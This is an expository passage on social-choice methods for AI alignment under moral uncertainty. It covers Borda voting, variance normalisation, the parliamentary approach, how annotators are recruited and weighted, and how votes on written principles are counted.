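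Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural measure would keep the result from depending on irrelevant details of the situation. He also objects that Borda treats the places in a ranking as equal steps, which imposes a scale on theories that only order options. His alternative keeps every option that no other option covers, where X covers Y if X beats Y and every option that beats X also beats Y. In the hiring case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three remain whether or not the duplicate, the second graduate, is included, and the manager still has to decide whom to hire.

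Some theories do measure how much better one option is than another, and Borda discards that information. Suppose A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another. With equal credence in each theory, the Borda scores tie, although B is close to the best option under both. MacAskill and colleagues instead rescale each theory's values to have the same variance before averaging them, and B wins. They reject the simpler method of giving every theory the same best and worst values, because it can let 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying outweigh 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism, even when a lie would save someone's family from a murderer. The choice of scale acts as a second set of weights, as it did with the hospital's speed and safety marks.

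Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that both the Borda count and this rescaling can recommend a series of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. For example, suppose someone using the Borda count gives three theories equal credence and faces three proposals in turn. Each proposal is worth 1 according to two of the theories and −3 according to the third, with a different theory assigning the −3 each time. The Borda count accepts each proposal by two to one, yet every theory values the three together at −1.

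The same thing could happen to people if training settles each prompt separately. Each of three groups of users could get its way on two minor questions but lose on the one that matters most to it.

Bargaining across decisions might prevent this. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and recommend doing whatever the delegates would agree on. Delegates who could make deals would have good reason to reject all three proposals. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates vote knowing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small minority then has some chance of winning, which gives the others a reason to compromise with it.

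Weighting moral theories by credence leaves open whose credence to use. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting as a way for machines to follow the varied moral views of a society. If a theory's weight is the share of people who believe it, weighting by credence is the same as weighting by number of supporters. If the weight is how likely the developer thinks the theory is to be true, one organisation's moral judgment decides everyone's weight, and a view that most users hold could end up with almost none.

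### Who supplies the labels

Conitzer and colleagues report that by 2024 researchers had recruited people to judge AI outputs through channels including the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork, the data companies Scale AI and Lionbridge, and a few purpose-built platforms. Bachmann and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in 2026, in which annotators may be laypeople or experts, often come through crowdwork platforms, and are typically not the system's stakeholders. A small number of decision-makers still make many of the important design choices.

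None of the grounds above would produce such a pool. Annotators get weight because they were available and accepted the pay. Groups that work faster get more weight, because a group's share of the labels acts as its vote. This may do little harm when the task is to spot a factual error, but it is much harder to defend when the labels determine how a chatbot discusses religion or how cautious it should be about medicines.

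Developers can correct part of this afterwards by reweighting labels. Suppose patients, pharmacists and lawyers supply 60%, 15% and 25% of the hospital's labels, but the hospital wants weights of 55%, 25% and 20%. If it counts each patient's label 0.92 times, each pharmacist's 1.67 times and each lawyer's 0.80 times, the winner changes from A to B. The hospital needs a record of who gave each label and some labels from every group, since a group that supplied none, like the food pantries' clients, stays at zero whatever the multiplier. If only two pharmacists took part, their personal quirks would count for a quarter of the total.

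Better ways of choosing annotators avoid some of these problems. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting them the way representative citizens' assemblies are selected, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting people delegate their feedback to someone they trust. A representative sample gives each person roughly equal weight, while delegation gives more weight to those trusted by the most people.

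Later technical decisions can undo a careful selection of whose preferences to count. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, points out that a system that chooses its own next question also determines who gets asked, and that in DPO the choice of starting model affects whose preferences count more. *Whose?*, the textbook version of the same chapter, warns that clicks and other behaviour may not reflect what people want when they are tired or short of time, and that a system that optimises for this behaviour can systematically disadvantage them.

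Written principles raise the same question at an earlier stage. Conitzer and colleagues note that Constitutional AI's creators acknowledged choosing its first principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". They point to a 2023 project by Ganguli and colleagues and a 2024 one by OpenAI as more principled approaches. Public input of this kind lets more people contribute, but the organisers still have to decide how to count their views.

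Suppose 70% of participants belong to one political camp and 30% to another. One proposed principle has the support of 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, and a second has the support of 60% of each. The first wins by 66% to 60% if every participant has equal weight, but the second wins by 60% to 50% if the two camps do. If a developer publishes the winning principle without the counting rule, the smaller camp cannot tell whether the principle had broad support or won only because the larger camp has more members.
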